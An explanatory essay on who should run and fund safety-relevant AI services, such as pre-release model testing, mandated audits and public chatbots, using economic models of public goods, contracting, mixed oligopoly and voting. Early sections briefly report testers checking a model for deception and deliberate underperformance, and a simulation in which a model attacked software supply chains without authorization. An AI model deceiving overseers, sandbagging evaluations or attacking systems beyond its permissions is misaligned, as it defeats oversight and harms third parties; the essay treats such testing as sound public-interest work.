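# Public versus commercial provision of safety-relevant AI: who supports it and why

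## Who can run and who can pay for safety-relevant AI

Safety-relevant AI services are those whose quality affects people other than the buyer. A bad summary of a company's meetings harms the company that bought the software, but a model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers harms patients who had no part in the purchase. Governments, companies and non-profits all supply such services, and the political questions are which of them should do so and whether taxpayers should pay.

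One such service is pre-release testing, in which outside specialists get an early version of a powerful model and try to find out what damage it could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outsiders tested GPT-5 for deception, the ability to work independently for long stretches, help with laboratory biology and skill at cyberattack. Testers in biology and cybersecurity tried models both with and without their safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Others read the model's written-out reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose.

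The testers can be private or public. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of a later OpenAI model by the security firm Irregular, which gave the model objectives on real software and devices and counted how many it achieved. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations with the same model and found that it attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

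A less familiar service is a chatbot that people can use free or at cost, with safety terms set by a public body. That body might decide, for example, which requests the model refuses or how it responds to children. South Korea comes closest to a large working example. The Korea Times' *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026) describes AI for All, a programme that will offer citizens free AI services through messaging apps, phone calls and text messages. The match is only partial, because press accounts emphasise conditions on price and the use of Korean models more than safety settings.

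In both examples, the people with the most at stake may never use the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a 2026 state law, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

### Running a service and paying for it

People use the word "public" for two separate decisions. Public provision means a public body runs the service with its own staff. Public funding means taxes pay for the service, whoever runs it. A government can do both, as with a state hospital, or it can pay private firms to run the service. It can also do neither and instead require companies to buy the service from private suppliers, which is called mandated private provision.

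The literature on "public AI" partly merges the questions of who funds AI and who runs it. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as "publicly accessible AI models funded, provisioned, and governed by governments or other public bodies". Read strictly, this requires all three. A few paragraphs later, the paper loosens the definition to models that are "publicly funded and/or provisioned", provided that accountable public bodies govern them. The looser definition covers a government that hires a telecoms company to run its chatbot. It also covers the forms that Vincent and colleagues have in mind, which include a national AI agency modelled on a health service, library-like organisations that help people use a range of models, and a public option, meaning a public service that people may use instead of a commercial one.

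| Arrangement | Real instance | Who runs it | Who pays | Who picks the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run and tax-funded | UK AI Security Institute | A government directorate | Taxpayers | The government |
| Privately run and tax-funded | South Korea's AI for All | Three company-led consortia | Taxpayers, in part | The science ministry |
| Privately run and legally required | Annual audits in Illinois, from 2028 | Independent auditors | The developer | The developer |
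| Voluntary and company-paid | OpenAI's outside assessments | Firms and non-profits | OpenAI, unless the assessor declines | OpenAI |

None of the four cases is entirely public or entirely commercial. AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, but it tests models that belong to companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements, so it needs a developer's consent for this access even though it has its own budget and staff.

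The Korean services are the work of teams under SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's 'AI for all' launches Dec. 15*. So far, the state is funding them only in part. It is supplying 512 advanced Nvidia chips in 2026 and plans to subsidise running costs from 2027, according to TechRadar's *'Other governments will be watching this closely'*. This is probably what Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, call "outsourced provision", in which governments contract private labs to deliver models and computing power. They distinguish this from direct public services such as Sweden's GPT-SW3, a language model built for Swedish and other Nordic languages.

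Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the Illinois Act as the first in any US state to mandate independent audits of leading AI developers. The audit rule applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has met the Act's requirements, chiefly that it write, publish and follow a safety framework. This audit is narrower than a pre-release test, because the auditor can complete it without trying to make the model do anything dangerous.

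Economists call an arrangement "issuer-pays" when the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. The name comes from the banks that issued securities before 2008 and paid agencies to rate them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI evaluation now works this way, and that evaluators who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. OpenAI partly addresses this concern. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline on principle, and no payment depends on the result. Illinois law similarly bans payment that depends on the result, and it also forbids the developer and the evaluator from having a financial interest in each other. Neither OpenAI's policy nor the Illinois law prevents a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following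 year.

In the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, the law would require companies to pay fees, and an administrator run without input from companies or evaluators would assign and pay the evaluators. They base the design partly on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Taxpayers would pay nothing, and developers could not choose their own evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is less specific about the design but calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

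The evaluators in such a scheme would be independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority licenses or designates. In September 2026, California passed a law that allows organisations to obtain this status from the state but does not require developers to use them. Licensing is thus a role for government separate from running or paying for the service.

### Public goods, excludable services and spillovers

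Whether taxes should fund a service depends partly on what kind of service it is. Economists since Paul Samuelson, who formalised the idea in 1954, have called something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot stop people who don't pay from benefiting. If the supplier can stop them, the service is excludable. A spillover, or externality, is an effect on someone who is neither buyer nor seller.

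A published test result closely fits the definition of a public good, since anyone can read it and one reader's use doesn't reduce its value to others. When AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability, a bank in Brazil and a ministry in London could both use the finding. People who never read the results can also benefit, because if a developer repairs a fault that a tester found, everyone whom the fault would have exposed is safer.

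Goods like this tend to be underfunded when people pay for them individually. Suppose a round of testing costs £10 million and each of 60 million residents values it at 50 pence. The total benefit is £30 million, three times the cost, and a group should fund a test if its total benefit exceeds its cost. But no resident would pay £10 million for a benefit worth 50 pence, and each has a reason to let the others pay. This is the free-rider problem. Countries face a smaller version of it, since Brazil's bank contributes nothing to the British budget.

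How much the public learns from safety assessments depends largely on what is published. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving it. The Illinois Act requires developers to publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days, but lets them redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. Still, a finding that stays inside the company is an excludable product that the company has bought. Outsiders benefit from any repair that follows, but they can't judge whether it was enough or whether the company made one at all.

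Access to a chatbot is closer to an ordinary private service. The operator can require an account or a subscription, and each conversation uses chips that could have served someone else. When a model is openly released, anyone can copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, at almost no cost, but running it takes hardware and electricity. Tan and colleagues therefore call such models "impure public goods" or club goods, and compare them with a free library so vast that an ordinary reader cannot find a book without hiring a guide. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that argues for public investment in the field, wants access to be universal and "free or at-cost". Under that pricing, the operator could still exclude people, and someone else would pay for each further user.

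Chatbot access has a public side because safeguards against misuse also protect people who are not in the conversation. Vincent and colleagues worry that chatbots could be used to produce persuasive misinformation, make dangerous substances and find weaknesses in other people's systems. Suppose that moving one user to a chatbot with stricter safeguards costs £5 a month, and that the move is worth £2 to the user and £4 to outsiders. The move is worth making because its total value is £6, but the user will not pay £5 for it. A subsidy of £3 would lower the user's price to the £2 they are willing to pay. This argument supports public funding for only part of the cost, and only if the subsidy changes which service the person uses.

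### Why the difference matters for politics

No member of the public can opt out of the testing of a model. A citizen who thinks it useless still pays the tax and still gets whatever protection it brings. A citizen who wants twice as much cannot order an extra helping for one household. Short of financing an evaluator privately, which a rich donor might do, people who disagree have to settle on a common level, and the disagreement goes to legislatures and regulators. (Developers are in a different position. Where access is voluntary they can refuse the test, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that AISI would not get to test two companies' new models.)

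Users of a public chatbot can easily switch to a commercial one. Most commercial services have a free version, and ChatGPT alone had an estimated 23.45 million monthly users in South Korea when TechRadar described the government's plans. People who prefer a commercial model will keep using it while their taxes help fund the public one, and they may come to resent that. Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI risks irrelevance unless it is at least competitive with private options. Switching also weakens the safety argument for public provision, because the users most eager to get around a safeguard have the strongest reason to choose a service without it. A safe public tier might do a good deal for people who would otherwise meet harm by accident, but it can do little against deliberate misuse unless some rule binds the commercial services as well.

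A service that passes every economic test may still go unfunded. Public choice, the study of politics that treats voters, officials and lobbies as pursuing their own interests, offers one explanation. The 60 million residents who would each gain 50 pence from testing have little reason to follow a bill through its committees. A developer facing large fees, an evaluator hoping for contracts and an agency hoping for a bigger budget have much more reason to do so. The assumption of self-interest is a simplification, and voters may well support testing on principle, but it yields predictions specific enough to check against evidence.

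Several kinds of evidence bear on those predictions. Formal models predict which groups would support public funding if people behaved as assumed, including coalitions that few would guess, but they cannot establish that the assumptions hold. A field experiment that randomly varies who selects and pays an inspector gives the best evidence of cause and effect, though only for the industry and country where it took place. Working institutions have a record of budgets won, models tested and users attracted, but they are so few and so young that it is hard to tell whether their results come from good design or favourable circumstances.

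Surveys measure what people say they want, often without asking whether they would pay higher taxes for it. In conjoint experiments, people choose between whole proposals whose features the researcher varies at random, so they face some of the trade-offs that a simple question leaves out. Bills, submissions and public statements show what companies, legislators and campaign groups were willing to support under their own names. They are weaker evidence of motive, since a firm that endorses outside audits may want safer models, or may want rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

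## Models of a public service competing with commercial firms

The case for tax-funded safety depends on how much safety companies would supply anyway. A company that sells a model has some commercial reason to make it safe, since customers lose money when the model misbehaves and will pay more for one that misbehaves less. That reason is stronger when the company can collect more of the benefit.

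### Why commercial firms may supply too little safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a market in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build it into their businesses. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice to a customer who wants to cancel a booking. The agency then faces fines or damage to its reputation, while the provider bears none of these losses directly.

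Events happen in a fixed order. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency bargains with it separately over a fee for access, then decides how much further safety training to do with its own data. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/E^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents at the lowest level of training, and β measures how quickly training removes them. E is the effective amount of safety data. It equals x + y^ρ, where x is the agency's own data and y is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

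The provider's safety work helps every agency at once, so it can be very good value for the industry. But the provider pays for this work before it bargains over fees, and bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Suppose it gets half. If agencies pay by subscription, the provider will stop investing when half of their extra savings equals its extra cost, although the industry would gain from further investment until the full extra savings equalled that cost. With ρ at one half, Tsoy's formulas put the provider's safety data at a quarter of the amount that would maximise industry profit, as long as the agencies also do some training themselves. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each bargains alone, and nothing in the bargaining makes them pay jointly for a benefit they share.

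Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency that reduces its accident costs can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is their loss. A cost reduction is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the agency as to the industry, where m is the number of agencies and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit.

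The investment that maximises industry profit is a low benchmark because it ignores customers. Tsoy also calculates the investment that would maximise market welfare, meaning profits plus what customers gain from their purchases. With γ at 0.5, competition pushes agencies above this level only when there are at least eight of them. With fewer, they invest more than would maximise industry profit but less than would maximise market welfare.

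The provider doesn't always underinvest in safety. If its safety work is good enough that the agencies do none, rivalry between the agencies raises the amount they will pay for a safer model. If that rivalry is strong enough, it can make up for the provider getting only part of the gains.

In the model, a minimum safety standard for the provider raises total safety only if it exceeds what the agencies would have reached by themselves, because the agencies do less as the provider does more. A moderate standard can still save money, because the provider does once what each agency was doing separately. A subsidy to the provider could also correct the shortfall, and Tsoy notes that taxes on the companies involved could cover part of the cost. This argument supports public funding but gives no reason for the state to train models itself. Making the provider share the agencies' existing liability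 would achieve nothing, since the provider would pass the cost back to them in higher fees.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk from the model. It covers smaller errors that become rarer at a predictable rate as safety data grows, and in its main version the firms using the chatbot bear the cost of those errors. No company in such a chain would bear the full cost of a catastrophe on the scale that the Illinois Act describes. The finding that competition encourages safety among client firms therefore provides little evidence about dangers of that size.

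### Contracting out work that is hard to specify

A government that decides to pay for safety work must still choose between employing people to do it and hiring a company. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, argue that the choice depends on what a contract leaves out. For example, a prison contract can set the number of meals and the hours of guard training, but it cannot specify in advance what a guard should do in every fight.

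In their model, the manager of a service can put effort into cutting costs or improving quality. Cost cuts also lower quality in ways the contract doesn't forbid. A private contractor can cut costs without permission and keeps all the savings. If the contractor finds a way to improve quality, it has to persuade the government to pay extra, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. Because the government will weigh the damage to quality before it approves a saving, the manager has to weigh it too. But the manager gets at most half of the gain from any idea, and less if the government could replace the manager and use the idea anyway.

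An invented example shows how much the damage to quality matters. Suppose a manager who puts in effort x saves £20,000 times x, and that effort costs the manager £1,000 times x². A contractor who keeps the savings chooses x = 10, saving £200,000 for £100,000 of effort. If each pound saved destroys 20 pence worth of quality, society gains £60,000 after subtracting the lost quality and the effort. A public manager who gets half of the savings net of lost quality chooses x = 4, and society gains £48,000, which is £12,000 less than with the contractor.

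Now suppose each pound saved destroys 80 pence worth of quality. The contractor doesn't pay for lost quality and so behaves as before, but society is now £60,000 worse off. The public manager chooses x = 1, which avoids this loss but gains society only £3,000.

Hart and colleagues conclude that private operation is always cheaper and that its quality can be higher or lower. Private operation is better when cost cuts do little harm, as in rubbish collection. Public operation is better when cost cuts reduce the value of the service by almost as much as they save, and either there is little scope to improve quality or public employees have as strong an incentive to improve it as a contractor would.

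The evidence cited from prisons is suggestive but thin. Private prisons cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner, mostly because they paid guards less. In a comparison of three prisons in Tennessee, the private one recorded 214 injuries over fifteen months, while the two public ones recorded 21 and 51, though the prisons may have counted injuries differently. The contract for a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey specified the kinds of workers the company should hire, but the company employed guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses.

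Parts of AI evaluation are easy to put in a contract. A government can name a set of hacking tasks, fix the number of attempts and require a report on every result. Hart and colleagues similarly think private firms should build weapons, because the buyer can test whether a weapon performs as promised and because innovation matters greatly. Innovation matters in evaluation too, since testers need new methods whenever models gain new abilities. A private evaluator that can sell a better method has a stronger reason to develop one than a civil servant on a fixed salary.

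A contract for finding dangers that nobody has thought of is much harder to write. An evaluator could save money by using junior staff or giving up after a few failed attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and still deliver a report that met every requirement. The closest comparison in Hart and colleagues is foreign policy. They would leave it to government employees because events keep changing what the government wants done, and a contractor could demand more money at every change. By this reasoning, a government would buy routine test runs from private firms but employ its own people to search for unfamiliar dangers and decide what to test next.

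This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. The model assumes that the government can see the quality of the work, even if it couldn't prove it in court. With evaluation, the government often can't, because a report that finds no danger looks the same whether the AI system is safe or the tester was careless, and a careless public employee is as hard to spot as a careless contractor. The model also assumes that the government is the customer, so it leaves out the issuer-pays problem.

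The case for private supply is stronger for chatbots, because users choose for themselves. They can also judge fairly well whether a chatbot is quick, clear and useful to them. If customers can judge quality and easily switch, a company that lowers quality loses business. Hart and colleagues find that under perfect competition, private suppliers would then have exactly the right incentives, while a public manager would still have weak ones.

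Chatbot users have much less reason to care whether a chatbot would help a stranger write malicious code than whether it serves them well. Hart and colleagues consider letting convicts choose their own prisons but reject the idea because prisons would then compete by tolerating gangs and drugs, and perhaps by making escape easy. Some chatbot users would likewise choose the service that refused the fewest of their requests. Competition can therefore maintain the quality that users experience, but the safeguards that protect other people need a rule or a contract. If the government can specify and test those safeguards, it can let a company operate a public chatbot.

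These arguments assume an official who wants what is best for society, but Hart and colleagues also consider officials who don't. A politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, because a contractor with a valuable deal can pay a larger bribe than a prospective public manager. A politician who wants the support of public-sector unions will keep too much in-house. A country's choice between a government evaluator and private ones should depend partly on which of these problems is worse there.

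### A free service with limited capacity

Free public services often have queues, and a private competitor can profit from them. *Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) considers a market in which a free public service and a single profit-seeking firm offer the same thing. Each buyer wants one unit, and some value it more than others. The firm can supply any number of units at no cost, but the public service can supply only a share k of all buyers. If a larger share, d, applies, the public service holds a lottery in which each person has a k/d chance of being served. Buyers must choose between the firm and the lottery.

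A person who values the service at v can expect v × k/d from the lottery, and gets v − p from the firm if its price is p. A guarantee is worth more to people who value the service more, so there is a cutoff. Everyone above it buys from the firm and everyone below it enters the lottery. The firm can charge just enough to leave the buyer at the cutoff indifferent:

p = v(1 − k/d)

This price rises as the lottery becomes more crowded. When the firm serves fewer people, more people turn to the public service, which lowers everyone's chance of getting a place there and makes a guaranteed place worth more.

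Mekonnen illustrates the danger with an example in which a quarter of buyers value the service at 1, half at 4 and a quarter at 11. With no public service, the firm could charge 1 and sell to everyone for a profit of 1, charge 4 and sell to three quarters for a profit of 3, or charge 11 and sell to one quarter for a profit of 2.75. It charges 4, so the low group buys nothing and the middle group pays exactly what the service is worth to them. Only the high group gains, by 7 each, which makes total consumer surplus (what buyers gain beyond what they pay) 7/4.

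The government then introduces a free service for the low group, with room for a quarter of all buyers. If no one else used it, the whole low group would be served and consumer surplus would rise to 2. But the middle group was gaining nothing from the firm and now has a free alternative. To keep some of them, the firm would have to cut its price. Its best price would be 2, which would keep half of the middle group and leave the firm a profit of 1.

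The firm can earn more by no longer selling to the middle group. Three quarters of all buyers then compete for free places that can serve only one quarter, so each has a one in three chance. A member of the high group would get 11/3 on average from this lottery, and so will pay up to 22/3 (about 7.33) to avoid it. The firm charges that price, up from 4 because of the free competitor, and makes 11/6 (about 1.83).

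| Group | Share of buyers | Value of service | Surplus before | Surplus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Middle | 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| High | 1/4 | 11 | 7/4 | 11/12 |
| All buyers | 1 | | 7/4 | 5/3 |

Consumer surplus falls only slightly, from 7/4 to 5/3, but there is a large transfer between buyers. The low and middle groups, who make up three quarters of the population, are better off, and the high group loses slightly more than they gain. Whether the policy has failed depends on whose gains the government cares about, and this division would matter if the buyers could vote on the policy. The firm's profit, which was 3 before, also falls. The sum of consumer surplus and profits falls from 4.75 to 3.5, mainly because most people in the middle group used to get something they valued at 4 and now go without.

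More generally, Mekonnen proves that the firm will leave the public service with more demand than it can meet, whatever the service's capacity. Extra capacity still improves the lottery odds for everyone who stays with the public service, because the firm's response never cancels the whole benefit.

People who buy privately gain from an expansion of the public service only if the private price falls. An expansion improves the odds in the lottery, which pushes the price down, but the firm responds by serving a smaller group who value the service more, which pushes the price up. Everyone gains from every expansion if the firm loses customers quickly enough as it becomes more selective, or if the revenue it gives up by excluding one more buyer rises quickly enough. When valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the private price is (1 − k)/2, where k is the share of the population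 the public service has room for. A public service with room for half the population would cut the price from 0.50 to 0.25 and give people in the lottery a two in three chance of a place.

In a different example, only 5 per cent of buyers have valuations in the lower half of the range, so a private monopoly already serves nearly everyone. Consumer surplus falls as the public service's capacity grows from zero to about 1.2 per cent of the population, and rises after that. The sum of consumer surplus and profit keeps falling until capacity reaches nearly 24 per cent. The risk of harm is therefore greatest when the public service is small and the market already reaches most people. With enough capacity, consumers are always better off than under the monopoly alone, although these figures leave out the taxes that pay for the service.

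More private competitors weaken the effect. A monopolist that turns away customers to lengthen the public queue gets the whole benefit of the higher price. When there are several firms, a firm that turns customers away loses those sales but shares the benefit with its rivals. Mekonnen finds that as the number of firms grows, private supply expands, prices fall and the odds in the lottery improve. In the limit, the price falls to the firms' cost, which the model sets at zero, and the public service has exactly as many users as it can serve. The market for ordinary chatbots is closer to this competitive case, since several large companies offer free versions. A monopolist could do more damage in a specialised market, such as a kind of biological testing that only one private evaluator can perform.

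The effect also depends on making people choose between the public and private services. If everyone can try the public service first and buy privately if they lose the lottery, the firm can't lengthen the queue, and it charges the same price as an ordinary monopolist. This is closer to how people use chatbots, since someone who reaches a limit on one can open another. Under this arrangement, every expansion of public provision helps everyone who values the service. But people who could have afforded the private service now compete for the free places, which lowers the chances of those who depend on the free service.

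Mekonnen also considers a country that starts with only a crowded public service and then lets in a private firm. All buyers gain, because some leave the queue and the rest have better odds of being served. So the model does not support banning commercial services to protect a public one.

### A public firm that tries to maximise total welfare

The public service in Mekonnen's model has a fixed size, but a state-owned company can adjust its output in response to competitors. It can also make things worse even when it tries to do the most good. Economists call a market with a few large firms, at least one of which has a different aim from the rest, a mixed oligopoly. The main result comes from *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989), which compares four arrangements: the public firm maximises welfare and chooses its output at the same time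 as its rivals, maximises welfare and chooses first, maximises profit, or belongs to an industry that the government owns entirely. When there are enough private firms, a public firm that cares only about welfare does best by maximising profit.

Poyago-Theotoky's *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (2024), a survey of this literature, sets out the equations behind the result. Welfare is consumer surplus plus all firms' profits. Every firm makes the same product and has the same costs, and each extra unit costs more than the last. Private firms hold back output to keep the price up, while the public firm keeps producing until the price equals the cost of its last unit.

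Suppose the price equals 100 minus total output, and a firm's tenth unit costs 10 to make, its twentieth costs 20, and so on. With one public firm and three private ones, the public firm makes about 28.6 units, each private firm makes 14.3 and the price is 28.6. The public firm's last unit costs twice as much to make as a private firm's. If the public firm maximised profit instead, all four would make 16.7 units and the price would rise to 33.3. Customers would buy less, but dividing production equally would make those units cheaper to produce. Total welfare would rise from 3,878 to 3,889 before fixed costs, which are the same either way.

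The result is reversed when the public firm has only one or two private competitors. With one, welfare is 3,200 if the public firm maximises welfare and 3,125 if it maximises profit. With two, the figures are 3,611 and 3,600. In this example, the public firm's attempt to maximise welfare lowers total welfare once it has three private rivals, but only by about 0.3 per cent, whereas it raises welfare by 2.4 per cent when there is one rival. The theorem gives more reason to expect little from a public firm in a crowded market than to abolish it.

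The argument for making the public firm pursue profit disappears if it can commit to its output before the others choose theirs, because it can then take their reactions into account and limit its own output. An earlier working paper by De Fraja and Delbono (1986), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*, traced the inefficiency to cases where the public firm cannot move first. A government might be able to move first by announcing the size of a public chatbot's computing budget several years ahead and keeping to it.

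Poyago-Theotoky describes work by the economist Toshihiro Matsumura on partly privatised firms, which give some weight to welfare and some to profit. He found that when there is a private competitor, the best arrangement is always a mix of the two aims.

The work on research may be the part of this literature most relevant to AI. If companies can easily copy each other's discoveries, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for them. Poyago-Theotoky found in earlier work that a public firm can help, because it still has a reason to pursue a discovery when others will benefit from it. A method for detecting deception in models would be a good candidate for public research, since any developer could adopt it once it was published. A public body that concentrated on such methods would also avoid routine tests that private evaluators could do more cheaply.

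All these models assume that a public firm competes fairly. *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* argues that public enterprises can have stronger reasons than profit-seeking firms to put rivals at a disadvantage, for example by creating barriers to new competitors. A body that tested commercial models and also ran its own chatbot would have an obvious opportunity to do so.

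### Assumptions that fit AI badly

Mekonnen's main model and the standard mixed oligopoly assume that the public and private products are equally good. A public chatbot may well be worse than the leading commercial ones. If everyone in Mekonnen's three-group example valued the public version half as much as the private one, the firm would still abandon the middle group, and it could charge the high group about 9.2 instead of 7.3 because the public alternative would be less attractive. Consumer surplus would fall to 5/6, half of what it was with an equally good public service. Lowering the public service's quality further would not raise the firm's price indefinitely, since the firm would return to its original price of 4 if nobody wanted the public service. In a more general version that allows for lower quality and a positive price, Mekonnen finds that the firm undercuts a sufficiently unattractive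 public option, which then has few users or none.

The assumption of fixed capacity is also doubtful. A government can rent more computing power within weeks if it has the money and someone has chips to spare, whereas it can add hospital beds only slowly. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes language models as serving additional users at almost no cost until the system becomes congested. Until then, the operator doesn't need to ration access, so the firm in Mekonnen's model has no queue to exploit. Once the system is congested, an operator is more likely to slow the service down or limit each person's messages than to hold a lottery, so people get a worse service instead of none. Capacity still matters when the state has promised only a certain number of chips, as in South Korea.

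The mixed-oligopoly result also relies on each extra unit costing more than the last, which is a problem if costs barely rise with use. Poyago-Theotoky shows that if every firm can produce any quantity at the same constant cost per unit, the public firm supplies the whole market at cost and the private firms produce nothing. If the public firm has somewhat higher costs, a public and a private firm can both survive, with the price equal to the public firm's cost and the private firm profiting from being more efficient. Which of these cases resembles chatbots depends on how close the services are to running out of chips, which can change from year to year.

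The most serious omission is harm to people outside the transaction. Hart and colleagues can include it, because they count quality as a benefit to society. Mekonnen's model and the standard mixed-oligopoly models include only benefits and losses to buyers and firms. In the three-group example, introducing the public service reduces private use from three quarters of the population to one quarter and lowers the total of profits and consumer surplus by 1.25. Suppose each private use causes harm worth h to outsiders and public use causes none. The change then prevents harm worth h/2, so society gains overall if h is more than 2.5, before counting the cost of running the service.

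That calculation assumes that people who leave the private service are as likely to cause harm as those who stay, which is doubtful for deliberate misuse. Tsoy adds a complication in an extension that counts uncompensated harm to customers. A safer model is cheaper for firms to use, so they use it more, which increases the number of accidents that training cannot prevent. If these accidents cause most of the uncompensated harm, the best level of investment in safety can be lower than if that harm were ignored.

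## Models of who votes and lobbies for public funding

In models of competition between public and commercial services, the government decides how large the public service should be. In a democracy, that decision depends partly on voters, who can compare what a service would give them with what it would add to their taxes. It also depends on organised groups, which often have far more at stake than any one voter.

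### Voting when people must choose one service

If each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. At least half of voters prefer it to anything higher, and at least half prefer it to anything lower. A private alternative can disrupt this pattern of preferences. For example, a household might like an excellent public school best, a private school with low taxes second, and a mediocre public school least, because it would pay for the mediocre school and still want to leave.

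Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, study a vote on the quality of a tax-funded service when people can buy a private one instead but must still pay the tax. In one case, no other policy can defeat the one that the voter with the median income prefers. In the other, there may be no undefeated policy, but if there is one, the pivotal voter, whose preferred policy wins, has an income below the median. Middle earners who use the public service want to spend more on it, but poor and rich voters together outvote them. The poor also use the service but would rather keep more of their money for other things, while the rich buy the private service and so get nothing for their tax.

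The outcome depends on whether richer users of the public service want a higher tax rate than poorer users. Richer people usually want better quality, but under a flat-rate tax someone with twice the income pays twice as much for the same improvement. Epple and Romano (2012), in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers*, compare two elasticities. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage increase in the quality people want when their income rises by 1 per cent, and the price elasticity is the percentage decrease when the price rises by 1 per cent. If the income elasticity is larger, and the service takes a modest share of people's spending, richer users want a higher tax rate, and the poor and the rich then vote on the same side. If the price elasticity is larger, the preferred rate falls steadily as income rises, and the voter with the median income is pivotal.

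An illustration with invented numbers shows how the coalition forms. Three groups of equal size earn 20, 50 and 300. Each person's wellbeing is

−1/c − 0.01/q

where c is private consumption and q is the quality of the service. Both terms are negative, and more of either good brings the total closer to zero. A flat tax pays for the public service, and its users share the money equally. Anyone can instead buy quality privately at a price of 1. With these preferences the income elasticity is 1 and the price elasticity is about 0.55, so richer users want a higher tax rate.

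Someone who goes private and has m left after tax does best by spending one eleventh of it on the service, which gives a wellbeing of −1.21/m. The public service is a little more complicated. Average income is 123.33, so a tax rate of t raises 123.33t per person. If only the low and middle groups use the service, two thirds of the population share this money and each user gets a quality of 185t. A user who earns y has a wellbeing of −1/(y(1 − t)) − 0.01/(185t), which is highest when

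t/(1 − t) = 0.1 × √(y/185)

The right-hand side is 0.0329 for the low group and 0.0520 for the middle group, so their preferred tax rates are about 3.2 and 4.9 per cent.

At a tax rate of 4.9 per cent, a high earner keeps 285 after tax. Their wellbeing would be −0.0046 if they used the public service, which has a quality of 9.1, and −0.0042 if they bought privately. High earners therefore buy privately and prefer a tax rate of zero. They would also prefer no tax to funding a public service good enough for them to use. The best such service for them would require a tax of 13.5 per cent and give them a wellbeing of −0.0045, compared with −0.0040 if they paid no tax and bought privately.

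| Group | Wellbeing × 1,000 with no tax | At 3.2% | At 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (earns 20) | −60.5 | −53.3 | −53.7 |
| Middle (earns 50) | −24.2 | −22.4 | −22.1 |
| High (earns 300) | −4.03 | −4.17 | −4.24 |

If the middle group proposes 4.9 per cent, the low and high groups both vote for 3.2 per cent instead. If the high group proposes abolishing the service, the low and middle groups vote to keep it. No other tax rate would beat 3.2 per cent, the low group's favourite, although the middle group has the median income.

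### Voting when people can top up

Many services allow people to add to what the state provides, as when parents of public school students pay for tutoring. Epple and Romano (1996), in *Public Provision of Private Goods*, find that under standard assumptions some policy can then always win a majority vote. The pivotal voter has either the median income or a lower one, depending on preferences. A majority prefers this mixed regime both to leaving everything to the market and to government provision with no private purchases, and total spending on the service is higher than under either alternative.

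The same three groups show why. Suppose the government bans private purchases, so that everyone uses the public service. The low group then prefers a tax rate of 3.9 per cent, the middle group 6.0 and the high group 13.5, and the middle group's rate wins. Now suppose people can top up. A high earner's income of 300 is 2.43 times the average, so they pay 2.43 in tax for each unit of public quality but could buy the same unit privately for 1. High earners therefore want no public service. The other two groups pay less than 1 in tax per unit and want the same rates as before, so the low group's 3.9 per cent wins.

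| Regime | Tax rate | Public spending | Private spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market only | 0 | 0 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Government only | 6.0% | 22.1 | 0 | 22.1 |
| Public service with top-ups | 3.9% | 14.3 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

The spending figures are for three people, one from each group. The low and middle groups prefer the mixed regime to the market because high earners pay for most of the public service. The low and high groups prefer the mixed regime to government provision alone because both want a tax rate below 6 per cent, and the high group also wants to buy more. The mixed regime therefore wins both votes by two to one.

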